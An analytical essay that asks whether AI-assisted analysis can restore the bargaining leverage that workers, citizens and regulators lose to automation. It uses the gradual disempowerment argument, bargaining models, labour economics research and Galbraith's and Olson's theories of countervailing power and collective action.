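# Whether AI tools for citizens, regulators and unions can offset their lost leverage

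## What is being claimed, and what would count as offsetting lost leverage?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. The worry is that firms and governments listen to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and will listen less as AI takes over those roles. A common reply is that AI also strengthens the people who would resist. Workers, regulators and campaign groups can now get legal analysis, monitoring and drafting cheaply, and governments can tax the wealth AI creates to fund oversight.

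A payroll clerk whose employer is moving her department's work to software might think she was unfairly chosen for redundancy. A few years ago she would probably have needed a lawyer or union official to write a convincing grievance, but now a chatbot can write one the same evening. Both AI-related job cuts and AI-assisted complaints are becoming common in Europe. *European Employers Face Uncertain Outlook Amid Accelerating AI Adoption* (Littler, 2026) reports that the share of European employers cutting jobs because of AI has risen from 13% to 28%, and that employees increasingly use AI in disputes. Littler, a law firm that acts for employers, surveyed nearly 500 executives, in-house lawyers and HR leaders, so the finding about disputes reflects what managers think their staff are doing. *AI-assisted employee complaints are on the rise* (Colletta, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters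 of European business leaders had seen more AI-assisted complaints, grievances or legal claims. That figure was published the same week and may come from the same survey.

The quality of such documents varies. Justice Hatcher, president of Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, used ChatGPT to prepare an unfair-dismissal application and a witness statement in less than ten minutes. The chatbot also invented parts of the dismissal and suggested how much compensation to expect, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. Hatcher thought such tools open legal routes to more people but give false hope to those with weak cases. He has also told barristers that AI is driving up the number of applications, according to the Commission's *AI and increased workload at the Commission* (2026).

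Even if the clerk's grievance is accurate and well argued, her employer still needs a reason to act on it. If software does the payroll, she gains nothing by threatening to resign, and a strike by her department would not stop the work.

Leverage is the ability to make another party change course by harming its interests or withholding something it needs. Analytical capability is the ability to find facts, work out what they imply and put a case. The chatbot raised the clerk's analytical capability in the same month that the payroll software lowered her leverage. She is a corrector, meaning a citizen, union, regulator, court or campaign group trying to change how a more powerful organisation behaves. Her employer is a delegating organisation, meaning a firm or government that gives AI systems work or decisions that people used to handle.

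A change in British law shows that leverage can shift without any change in analytical capability. From January 2027, employees can claim unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years, and there will be no cap on compensation. A bad dismissal can therefore cost an employer more, even though nobody has become better at arguing a case. Employers are already looking for ways to avoid that cost. Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom* covers a survey of 501 UK employers by the insurance and consulting firm Gallagher, in which 48% said the changes made them more likely to use contractors or freelancers.

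### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The best-known statement of the argument is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It observes that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly, and identifies two mechanisms that keep them doing so. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, which keeps them responsive without anyone intending it. In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Firms make things that people want largely because people have wages to spend. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices, and even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues trace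 much of the spread of schooling and political rights to governments' need for citizens.

AI weakens both mechanisms. A union loses leverage when the employer can replace its members with machines, and a boycott loses force when households have less to spend. The dependence shrinks too. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens productive or content, much as some oil states have been able to ignore theirs. This can happen without anyone planning it, because firms that keep humans in charge of decisions lose business to firms that do not, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Changes in one system also drive changes in others, since a company that grows rich by automating can spend some of the money on lobbying for rules that let it automate more. Eventually, Kulveit and colleagues argue, people could lose any meaningful ability to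 command resources or influence outcomes, and they might be unable to regain it.

The argument rests on mechanisms and historical parallels, and its crucial mechanism is hard to test because, as its authors point out, nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that did not rely on human labour. It also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios in general for assuming uninterrupted progress. Progress has been very fast so far, but employers do misjudge what they can automate. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expects them to quietly reverse half of those layoffs, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages. Employers would then still need people, but those people would be in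 a weaker position than before.

### The reply, and a doubt about the premise

The first half of the reply concerns correctors. Large organisations have always been able to buy analysis, and their opponents mostly have not. A company with forty lawyers gains little from one more, while a tenant or small union that has never had a lawyer gains a great deal. If AI makes competent analysis nearly free, the side that lacked it should therefore benefit more. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), where "intelligence curse" is another name for the worry that most people lose power once their labour loses its value. He proposes giving every person an AI representative that is loyal to them and as capable as anyone else's. It would invest their savings, pursue their interests and warn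 them if, for instance, voters were about to lose control of a democracy. He thinks most of the problem would go away if people got such representatives early enough. The timing matters because he hopes people will negotiate while they still have bargaining power.

The second half concerns money. An economy that AI makes much richer can afford more inspectors, better-funded courts and free legal help, and it can pay people an income that does not depend on a job. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes one source of revenue, a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. It urges governments to pass the tax soon, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens whose work they no longer tax.

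Kulveit and colleagues do not reject any of this outright, and they recommend developing AI delegates to advocate for people, investing in tools for collective bargaining and taxing AI revenue progressively. But they disagree with the reply about how much these measures can achieve, since they say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to build versions of all these tools anyway but doubts that they address the central problem. He thinks people's influence depends on what they can do if others ignore them, such as not turning up for work.

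A commenter on Greenblatt's proposal raised the same difficulty by asking what moves an AI representative is supposed to make for a manual worker whom robots hopelessly outclass. The worker has nothing to bargain with, and good advice doesn't change that. This is the central objection to the first half of the reply. But it assumes that a worker who can't compete with robots has also lost everything else that gives people power, and the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that this follows.

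Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), accepts that wages may disappear. But he argues that if AI systems do the work and own nothing, all income goes to the humans who own capital, and their own AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than half and distribute the proceeds. People with formal power over a state would keep it, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were losing it. He also sketches a scheme in which the state gives everyone a sum from AI taxes, requires them to invest it and lets them draw only the returns, so that incomes no longer depend on a new political decision each year. Because the process is gradual, he adds, people can watch it happen and respond with better tools than they have today.

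If Davidson is right, people who keep their wealth and their votes may not lose much leverage. But he thinks that only a small fraction of people will own significant capital, and he agrees that states may stop serving citizens whose labour has no value. He disputes the claim that everyone, including presidents and the heads of AI companies, loses power. The payroll clerk, by contrast, has a vote and perhaps a small pension, so the objection holds for her only if her vote still counts and the state carries out something like his investment scheme.

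Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it, so people rely more on the state once they live on capital. Another commenter, defending him, noted that a worker who loses her savings can still earn, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Kulveit also doubted that formal power remains real power, since British officials collect taxes in the King's name but the King has almost no say over the money. A reader objected that English kings did not lose their power imperceptibly, since Parliament's supporters beheaded one and drove out another. This objection weakens the idea that power slips away quietly, but it also suggests that formal titles depend on leverage, because they hold only as long as someone can punish defiance.

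### Four steps of correction

Changing how a powerful organisation behaves takes four steps, and AI tools bear on them unequally.

1. See the harm. Somebody has to find out what the organisation is doing and to whom. The clerk knows that she lost her job. Only the employer's records would show that its software marked down everyone who had taken sick leave.
2. Make the case. The facts have to become an argument that a manager, court, minister or newspaper can follow and check.
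3. Act together. Enough people have to join in that the organisation cannot deal with them one at a time.
4. Impose a cost. The organisation has to lose something if it carries on, such as output in a strike, money in a fine, customers, or an election.

The first two steps draw mainly on analytical capability, and leverage lies in the fourth. The third, acting together, needs some of both: software can find the clerk's former colleagues and draft the letter to them, but they still have to decide to take a risk. A gain at an early step can carry through to the last one, most obviously where an institution with power of its own will act on a good argument. For example, a tribunal can order compensation for a worker whose labour nobody needs. The first half of the reply is most promising in such cases, but the outcome depends on the institution's capacity. At the end of June 2026 British employers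 faced 537,000 open tribunal claims, and new ones were arriving much faster than tribunals could resolve them. AI is at most one cause among several. Of the employers in Gallagher's survey who reported more bullying, harassment or discrimination disputes, a third named AI-drafted complaints as a factor. A tool that speeds up only the drafting adds more claims to the backlog.

### Absolute and relative gains

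It is easy to show that AI lets citizens, regulators and unions do things they could not do before, which is an absolute gain. A relative gain is harder to achieve, because it requires them to keep pace with the organisations they are trying to correct. Suppose a labour inspectorate uses AI to review 3,000 automated dismissals a year instead of 1,000, while employers' use of AI raises the number of such dismissals from 10,000 to 100,000. The inspectorate's reviews triple, but the share of dismissals it checks falls from 10% to 3%.

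Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar pattern in culture. Modern tools and digital media have helped many Indigenous artists in North America produce more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. They use "relative disempowerment" for cases like this, where people live well but lose influence, and "absolute disempowerment" for cases where people struggle to meet basic needs.

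The dispute is about relative gains. Leverage is a relation between two parties, so any improvement in what a citizen, regulator or union can do has to be measured against what the other side can now do, including what it can do without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. If they are right, an inspectorate's job would get harder with every year of automation. An absolute gain can be enough, however, where a law sets a fixed standard and a court enforces it. A worker then needs a case good enough to meet the standard, and an employer with a cleverer system may gain little from it if the facts are plain.

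AI tools would offset lost leverage if correctors who use them could still make delegating organisations change course about as often, and on matters as important, as they could when those organisations needed them. The measure is therefore how many decisions change and how important they are, rather than how many grievances are filed or documents analysed. A weaker result, in which correctors lose influence but can still regain it, would also be worth having because it would not be permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence combined with the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. Correctors would still have a way to restore theirs as long as a tribunal could fine a large employer and voters could remove a government.

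## Can better analysis restore the bargaining power of people who are no longer needed?

Economists have a standard model of how two sides divide a gain that neither could make alone. They call it Nash bargaining, after the mathematician John Nash. Suppose a worker and a firm can produce something together. Each also has a fallback, meaning what that side gets if they reach no agreement. The worker's fallback might be another job or unemployment benefit, and the firm's might be a different worker, an empty post or a machine. Neither side will accept less than its fallback, so all they can really negotiate over is the surplus, which is the output minus both fallbacks. The worker gets her fallback plus some share of the surplus, and the firm gets the rest:

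wage = worker's fallback + s × (output − worker's fallback − firm's fallback)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that economists usually call the worker's bargaining weight, and the model takes it as given. It can stand for bargaining skill, meaning how well she reads the firm's position, prepares her case and holds out. The formula gives the wage that maximises (wage − worker's fallback)^s × (output − wage − firm's fallback)^(1 − s), the product of the two sides' gains, weighted by s.

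Suppose a payroll clerk produces 100 a day for her employer. She could earn 40 elsewhere, and the firm would make 20 if it left her job unfilled. Employing her therefore yields a surplus of 40 over what the two would get separately. If her share of that surplus, s, is 0.5, her wage is 60. An AI adviser that shows her what the firm can afford and what other clerks have settled for might raise s to 0.7 and her wage to 68. Her wage would then rise 13% for the price of a subscription, provided the employer's own AI does not cancel the increase.

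Then payroll software comes on the market that could replace her and leave the firm with 55. The surplus shrinks to 5 and her wage falls to 42.5. The adviser's value to her falls from 8 a day to 1. Even a negotiator who captured the whole surplus would get only 45.

| Worker's fallback | Firm's fallback | Surplus | Wage at s = 0.5 | Wage at s = 0.7 | Wage at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 68 | 80 |
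| 40 | 55 | 5 | 42.5 | 43.5 | 45 |
| 30 | 55 | 15 | 37.5 | 40.5 | 45 |

However well she argues, her wage cannot exceed the output minus the firm's fallback, because the firm would do better by refusing to pay more. If the software improves until the firm's fallback exceeds 60, no wage suits both sides and the job ends.

In the table's last row, the clerk's own alternatives have also got worse, which may already be happening. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, combined US data on workers and vacancies with measures of how far AI reaches into different jobs. They found that since large language models arrived, the rates at which workers find jobs and switch between them have fallen more for those with high AI exposure and adoption than for other groups. Other things also hurt office hiring in those years, so AI may not explain the whole difference.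 But whatever the reason, a clerk who can't easily move to another payroll department has a weaker fallback, and the firm can pay her less.

### How the option to automate lowers wages

In the example the clerk's wage falls by almost a third although she still does the job. Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, model this effect across a whole labour market. In each period a firm with an unfilled post draws a random cost of automating it. If the cost is low enough, the firm installs a robot and withdraws the vacancy. Otherwise it advertises the post and bargains over the wage with anyone it finds. If it finds nobody, it keeps the vacancy and may automate it later. An open vacancy is therefore worth something to the firm, and that value is its fallback in the wage bargain. Cheaper automation raises this value and so lowers wages, even for people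 whom no robot ever replaces.

An early draft of *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020) switched off automation in its model and gave workers a smaller bargaining weight instead, to see whether the effect would be the same. The smaller weight dampened wages much less than automation did, and after one kind of economic shock, wages fell with automation but rose with the smaller weight. Giving the firm a better fallback therefore differs from making workers less skilful bargainers, so there is little reason to expect that AI advisers would undo the effect of that fallback by making workers more skilful.

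The size of the effect is uncertain. Leduc and Liu fitted their model to US data from 1985 to 2018 on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity, to explain why the number of vacancies per job seeker swings about 40 times as much as wages do. In their 2020 draft, removing automation from the model cut that multiple to about 9. The 2023 draft, *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, keeps the mechanism but estimates a smaller effect. According to a summary of that draft, removing the threat of automation reduces the multiple by only 36%, less than half the reduction in the 2020 draft.

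The same caution applies to their best-known figure. Workers' share of US business income fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. In the San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), Leduc and Liu estimated that it would have been 59.5% if automation had stayed at its long-run average, which attributes half of the fall to automation. That estimate comes from an early version of their model and may be too high. They also found that automation raised employment, because firms have more reason to create a job if they can automate it when they fail to fill it. Workers in their model mostly keep their jobs but lose pay.

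Evidence from outside the model is more limited. The 2023 draft compares 15 US industries and finds that when computers got cheaper, the industries easiest to automate had larger rises in vacancies and larger falls in unemployment. That supports the prediction about hiring but doesn't test the one about wages. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) looks at wages, using a US household survey and an index of how easily machines could do each occupation's work. It finds that wages are lower where the threat is greater, even where the machines haven't been adopted, and that the effect is larger where unions are stronger. But occupations that are easy to automate may also have been declining for other reasons.

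Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, deals with that problem better by using the spread of industrial robots in other rich European countries to separate the effect of the technology from local conditions in Germany. He estimates that workers at the average German manufacturer receive 79 cents of each extra euro they produce. Exposure to robots increased employers' power over routine workers, but only in parts of East Germany with weaker unions. This looks like the opposite of Arnoud's result, but Arnoud measured wages, and unionised workers may have had more surplus to lose. Byambasuren measured the gap between what workers produce and what they are paid, which a strong union may stop from widening.

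Philip Lane, the chief economist of the European Central Bank (ECB), similarly thinks that firms' growing use of AI will weaken workers' position, according to WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026). This effect has not yet shown up in collective agreements. A month earlier, the ECB (2026) reported that its tracker of negotiated wages pointed to a modest rise in wage growth, with 2.7% for the first half of 2027.

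The example holds output at 100, but AI might make the clerk more productive. If her output rose to 140 while the firm's fallback rose to 55, the surplus would be 45 and her wage 62.5, slightly above her original 60, though her share of the output would have dropped from 60% to 45%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the US economy is in roughly this position, so that more automation would raise average wages while reducing labour's share. Bargaining skill would then keep its value, since there would still be a large surplus to divide. This result depends on the software producing much more with her than without her. If it could produce 100 on its own, the firm's fallback would rise further and the surplus would disappear.

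### A harm that runs between firms

Automation can also harm people outside the bargain between a worker and a firm. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examines what this means for bargaining. In its model, several identical firms sell to a market that includes one another's workers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves money, but the worker then has less to spend. This lowers revenue at every firm, so the firm that cut the job bears only a fraction of the loss.

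In the paper's illustrative example, the wage for a task is 100, AI does the same task for 30, laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost pay, and workers spend half their income on what these firms sell. Each automated task then saves 70 and removes 35 of spending. With seven firms, the one that automates loses 5 of that 35 and its rivals together lose the other 30. Each extra task is harder to automate than the one before, so firms stop at some point. Under one assumption about how fast the difficulty rises, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn most if each stopped at 35%. Automating 65% wastes about three-quarters of the extra profit that stopping at 35% would have brought. Every firm can foresee this, but each still earns more by going past 35%, whatever the others do.

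Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then consider giving each worker an AI agent that bargains for her. Suppose the agents win severance pay for every automated task. Automation becomes more expensive for the firm, and laid-off workers spend some of the money, so the harm shrinks. But it disappears only if severance replaces all the lost income, which is 70 in the example. If severance is any lower, the firm ignores six-sevenths of the spending that its decision still removes from the market. That loss falls on the owners of rival firms. The workers who remain at those firms still get their wages, so they have nothing to negotiate about with the automating firm.

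Severance could still slow automation a great deal. By the same formulas, a payment of about 32 per task would reduce the rate to 35%. But workers would struggle to get it, because a firm with good software loses little by refusing, even if they have a more capable agent.

Agreements between firms don't work well either. If four of the seven held back together, they would still automate 50% of their tasks, because they would ignore the losses of the other three. Each of the four would also gain by cheating, and the others would find it hard to check. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task, set at 30 in this example, would bring firms back to 35%, since a government can demand payroll and purchasing records and doesn't need anyone's consent. A binding agreement across a whole industry might have some of the same effect. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building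 Worker Power in an AI Economy* explores two ways to get one, bargaining by sector and industry boards that set standards.

The model covers one industry over one period, and its main result depends on laid-off workers recovering only part of their income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, the harm would become a benefit and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the problem as a weakness in how markets work rather than a crisis already under way, and they accept that it may be too small to detect if people find new work quickly. The numbers are less reliable than the point about bargaining, which is that the two sides, however skilled, have no reason to protect people who are not part of the negotiation.

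### Tools that change the fallbacks

An AI tool that only improves the clerk's arguments raises s, the clerk's share of the surplus. Some tools could instead change the fallbacks, meaning what each side gets if they make no deal, and these matter much more once the surplus is small.

The simplest kind of tool finds her a better job. If it finds a post that pays 50, she can leave a firm that would never have paid her more than 45. This works if the post exists, but when every redundant payroll clerk uses the tool to apply for the same vacancies, it may change who gets them without adding any.

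A stoppage reduces what the firm gets without a deal. Suppose the firm would still get 55 from a post if one clerk left, but only 25 per post if the whole department walked out, because someone has to check the software's output. If the clerks bargain together, the surplus is 35 per clerk and the wage is 57.5, nearly what it was before the software arrived. Byambasuren's model points in a similar direction, since he suggests that routine workers may be hit differently partly because their unions bargain separately from those of other workers. Software can help the clerks find one another and plan the walkout, but they have to act while the firm still needs someone to check the output.

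Legal rights can also make it costlier for the firm to do without the clerk. Suppose dismissal gives her a claim worth 30, and she has an even chance of bringing it and winning. On average the claim would cost the firm 15 and bring her 15, so the firm's fallback drops from 55 to 40 and hers rises from 40 to 55. Her wage goes up from 42.5 to 57.5. If an AI adviser makes her more likely to claim and win, her wage rises further, so better analysis does give her leverage here. The gain is smaller if the tribunal takes years to hear her case, or if the firm avoids the risk by using contractors, as many British employers already say they might.

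Exposing misconduct is a less reliable bargaining tool. A potential loss to the firm affects the wage only if an agreement would prevent it. If a newspaper will print the story anyway, the firm loses the same amount whether or not it settles with the worker, so her bargaining position doesn't change. The story may still do good by bringing in a regulator or changing the law.

### Leverage that does not depend on work

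People no employer needs can still spend money, speak publicly, own things, use the courts and vote. They can use each of these abilities to put pressure on a powerful organisation, but some are much more secure than others.

Consumer spending is the source of leverage most like labour, because firms need customers too. A boycott can hurt a company that sells to the public, but a company that sells only to other firms or to governments can mostly ignore it. Boycotts also weaken as wages fall. *The AI Layoff Trap* models an economy in which firms as a group depend heavily on spending by the workers they lay off, but each firm bears only a small part of the loss it causes. A basic income would keep people spending, though in that model it gives firms no reason to automate less.

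Publicity works only when others, such as customers, investors, regulators or voters, act on it. It can also backfire. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by Boshuo Li and colleagues, which found that firms under scrutiny over labour issues invest in AI automation rather than in other kinds of IT. Bad press about how a company treats its staff may therefore lead it to employ fewer people.

Shares usually carry votes as well as an income, but most people own few shares, and fund managers normally control the votes attached to pensions. Ownership also does little to change how firms behave. In the example with seven firms, giving workers all the profits would reduce automation only from 65% to 61%, and no firm would choose to share profits. Ownership therefore protects people's living standards better than their influence, and even that protection depends on the state, as Kulveit pointed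 out.

Legal rights are stronger, since courts enforce them, but many workers' rights come with a job. Protection from unfair dismissal and the right to bargain collectively do not cover someone the firm never hired, so a firm that automates a vacancy owes them to nobody. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need more power of their own as employers deploy AI. Stronger bargaining law would help people still at work, perhaps including the clerk if it came soon enough. Rights that belong to everyone, such as those over property, contracts and personal data, remain after a job ends, though legislatures can weaken either kind.

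The remaining source of leverage is the vote, which people keep after losing their jobs and which counts the same whatever they earn. Voters can demand an automation tax, stronger rights or an income for people without work, so most other kinds of leverage depend on this one. But elections come every few years and cover every issue at once, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a country that taxes automation when others don't may push it abroad. Pensioners are the most encouraging example. Few employers need them, but they vote in large numbers and governments are wary of cutting their pensions. However, they also live among millions of workers who pay the taxes and could bring the country to a halt if a government stopped holding fair elections. Nobody knows how well votes would protect people in a country where no one had that power.

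## Does opposing power arise by itself when a powerful group appears?

People who lose influence have a reason to organise and win it back. If they reliably did so, gradual disempowerment would tend to correct itself, and AI tools would only have to speed up the correction. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made the best-known case for such a tendency in *American Capitalism* (1952). He used the term "countervailing power" for power that develops on the other side of a market to check a dominant seller, buyer or employer. In *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), he reprinted the central chapter and admitted that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

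### Galbraith's argument

Earlier economists expected competitors to keep a firm in check. A mill that overcharged would lose customers to another mill, and one that underpaid would lose its workers. Galbraith thought this no longer worked in industries with a few large firms, because newcomers found it hard to enter and the existing firms avoided undercutting one another. Such a firm could charge more or pay less than competition would have allowed. But the extra profit gave its customers, suppliers and workers a motive to organise, since they needed protection and could take a share of the profit if they became strong enough. Galbraith therefore thought people could usually rely on power on one side of a market to produce power on the other.

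Galbraith's clearest example was steel. In the early 1920s American steelworkers worked twelve hours a day and 72 hours a week, with a 24-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed over. A customer who disliked a mill's prices could buy elsewhere, but a steelworker usually couldn't move and needed the job. Galbraith attributed the steelworkers' union more to the companies' power than to its leaders' talent. He pointed out that the strongest American unions generally faced the strongest companies, such as those making cars, steel and rubber. Farm labourers had no important union, because most farmers had no excess profit for a union to claim. The exception was California, where large farmers did have power over their labourers, who had repeatedly tried to organise.

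Chain stores put similar pressure on manufacturers. A large chain could threaten to make a product itself, or offer one supplier all its business in return for a lower price. More often, its buyers kept a manufacturer unsure of the next order, which worked because losing such a large customer would be an immediate and heavy loss. *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power* (Vance, 1954), a hostile review from a Trotskyist journal, mentions one of Galbraith's examples, the retailer Sears, which bought car tyres for 29% to 40% less than the market price.

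In both examples the stronger side needed the weaker one. Manufacturers gave way because they needed the chain's orders, and steel companies needed steelworkers. The extra profit explains why people want to organise, but not whether they will win. When an employer automates, its profits may rise while its need for staff falls. The payroll clerk would then have more to gain from a union but less chance of getting it.

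### Where the check fails

Galbraith accepted that opposing power sometimes fails to appear. Small housebuilders never gained any hold over the large companies that sold them materials. Farmers tried for decades to build opposing power, with mixed results. Their co-operatives for selling crops couldn't control how much members grew, and a farmer who stayed out could get the higher price without holding back any crops. Co-operatives that bought fertiliser and fuel did better, because they could refuse outsiders a share of the savings. The selling co-operatives eventually needed the federal government to step in.

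For such reasons Galbraith thought that weak groups often needed help from the state. O'Connor (2014), in *Postwar Liberalism and "American Capitalism"*, quotes him calling this support "perhaps the major domestic peacetime function of the federal government". Even the steel example fits that claim better than the idea that opposing power arises automatically. Steelworkers lost a national strike in 1919, and the largest company, US Steel, signed a contract with their new union only in 1937, two years after Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act, which protected workers who organised. The twelve-hour day had ended in 1923, under pressure from President Harding and the public.

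Countervailing power also fails when demand is strong. A manufacturer with customers queueing for its goods can ignore any one buyer. An employer and a union can agree on a higher wage and pass the cost on in higher prices, so neither restrains the other, and Galbraith expected inflation to dissolve countervailing power throughout the economy. Weak demand is worse for workers, though, and he noted that even the strongest union loses some bargaining power when demand falls. Automation can also weaken a union by reducing demand for its members' work, and that demand might not recover as it usually does after a recession.

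### How his view changed

Some of Galbraith's first readers doubted that opposing power arises automatically. According to *When Berle and Galbraith brought political economy back to life* (Chirat, 2021), the lawyer Adolf Berle questioned whether power necessarily produces opposition. Berle and the economist Walter Adams also reminded Galbraith that governments sometimes help those who are already powerful. The political economist Charles Lindblom told him that if the state had to be one of the countervailing powers, it was harder to claim that the balance arose by itself.

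Galbraith gradually accepted much of this. In *The New Industrial State* (1967) he described large corporations that manage their customers through advertising and rely on the government to keep total spending high. Even unions had become part of the arrangement. Union contracts spared a corporation the uncertainty of an unruly labour market, as Robert Heilbroner explained in his review for The New York Review of Books. By *Economics and the Public Purpose* (1973), Galbraith thought that about a thousand giant firms dominated smaller businesses and much of the state. He still wanted weak groups to organise with government help, but he now thought voters would first have to free the government from corporate control.

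The Marxist economist Paul Sweezy reviewed that book, also in The New York Review of Books, and thought this was utopian. He doubted that public persuasion could dislodge people with so much wealth. He argued that only workers could do it, and that their power came from being indispensable to production, not from being a majority. If Sweezy was right, automation would remove the only force that could have carried out Galbraith's reforms.

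### What large buyers win, and for whom

The economist George Stigler attacked the theory at a meeting of the American Economic Association in December 1953, calling it "a dogma, not a theory" in a paper published the next year. He objected that Galbraith had not explained why two powerful parties bargaining with each other would eliminate monopoly profits when they could divide them. At the same meeting, Galbraith conceded that chain stores probably passed their savings on to shoppers because they had to compete with other shops. If so, ordinary competition produced much of the benefit he had credited to countervailing power.

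Later research supports part of his theory. *Countervailing Power* (Snyder, 2008) surveys why large buyers often pay less. They may be cheaper to serve, be able to make the product themselves, or buy so much that the supplier would struggle to sell it elsewhere. But studies of American markets for medicines and hospital services found that large buyers got discounts only where several suppliers competed, presumably because a buyer facing a monopoly had nowhere else to go. This weakens the hope that countervailing power will restrain the most dominant firms.

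Consumers often gain nothing when a large buyer wins a discount. A powerful buyer and a powerful supplier can both profit by charging the public more and sharing the proceeds. In *Countervailing Power*, Alexander (2020) reviews the evidence for the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger competition. According to work she cites by David Dranove and colleagues, a merger between middlemen, such as retailers or insurers, lowers consumer prices only if the suppliers face little competition, the middlemen face a lot, and the merging firms are not close rivals. A further condition concerns how closely the remaining firms compete for the same customers, and few markets meet all of these conditions. In American health care, some studies found that hospitals charged less where a few insurers dominated, but other research found that patients' premiums rose.

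Alexander nevertheless concludes that countervailing power reliably helps those who exercise it, which is why American law lets workers form unions and farmers form co-operatives that competition law would otherwise forbid. A union that restores its members' leverage has succeeded for them, even if customers pay more. But people outside any organised group, including those no employer needs, can't count on sharing the gains.

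### Why people with a shared interest may not organise

The farmers who stayed out of selling co-operatives illustrate a problem that the economist Mancur Olson analysed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each of them benefits whether or not she contributes. Benefiting without contributing is called free riding, and it is worst in large groups, where each member's share is small and nobody notices a missing contribution. A small group, or one person with a great deal at stake, may act without prompting.

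Suppose an insurer installs claims software that underpays a million customers by £20 a year each, gaining £20 million. Suppose too that a £2 million campaign would have an even chance of stopping the underpayment for a year, and that every pound adds equally to that chance. A customer who gives £5 raises the chance by 1 in 800,000. On average, her £5 saves customers £25 in total, but her own share is 0.0025p. If the insurer can reduce the campaign's chances at the same rate, each £5 it spends on lawyers protects £25, all of which it keeps. The insurer will therefore spend heavily and most customers will give nothing, although the two sides have the same amount at stake.

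Olson thought large groups overcome this problem only by compelling people to contribute or by offering something that only contributors get. Unions have done both, through workplaces where everyone must join and benefits for members. The farmers' buying co-operatives also kept their savings for members. A chain store doesn't have the problem, since a single company pays the buyers and keeps the discount. That may be why, in Galbraith's account, retailers needed no help from the state but workers and farmers did.

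People are less selfish than Olson's model assumes. They donate to campaigns, vote and go on strike out of anger, loyalty or a sense of duty. But a group that has to rely on those motives is at a disadvantage against a company that only needs to protect its profits.

### What AI removes from the problem

AI can make it easier to find, inform and coordinate people. Most of the insurer's customers wouldn't know that it had underpaid them. A chatbot could check a customer's claim against her policy. A campaign group could use AI to compare thousands of claims, find the pattern, contact the people affected and draft the complaint.

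Suppose all this cuts the cost of the campaign from £2 million to £200,000. A £5 donation then achieves ten times as much, and the donor's own share of the benefit rises from 0.0025p to 0.025p, but she still has no selfish reason to give. Free riding stops mattering only when the work becomes so cheap that one person or organisation will pay for all of it. A customer with an even chance of getting back £20 might spend up to £10 on her own, and an angry volunteer or a consumer charity might spend thousands. AI could make much investigation and drafting cheap enough for one of them to fund alone, so that a group no longer needs its members' money for that work.

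A strike doesn't get cheaper in the same way, because most of its cost is the pay that strikers give up. If the payroll department won a rise by walking out, a clerk who stayed at her desk would get it too, without losing any pay. Software can collect pledges that take effect only when, say, 80% of the department has signed, so nobody has to walk out alone. But a clerk who expects the others to reach 80% without her can still choose not to sign.

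Fear of reprisal also remains. The insurer's customers risk little by complaining, but a worker can lose her job and a tenant her home. An anonymous chat group may protect people while they plan, but an employer can see who joins a strike, and employers have their own monitoring software. Finally, people need something to withhold. The insurer's customers can move to a competitor if one treats them better, but clerks whose work the software already does have little to withhold, however well AI coordinates them.

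### Help from the law

Some present-day advocates of countervailing power want the law to make organising easier. The legal scholars Andrias and Sachs (2021), in *Constructing Countervailing Power*, argue that this could help lower-income groups match the political influence of the wealthy. They explain in OnLabor's *Law and Organizing for Countervailing Power* that they mean tenants, debtors and people on welfare as well as workers. Besides the 1935 labour law, The Forge, a magazine for organisers, cites the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which obliged banks to serve local communities and so gave campaigners a specific duty to hold them to. Andrias and Sachs also discuss what groups need to organise, including money, information and places to meet. AI makes the information much cheaper, but groups still need someone to provide the money.

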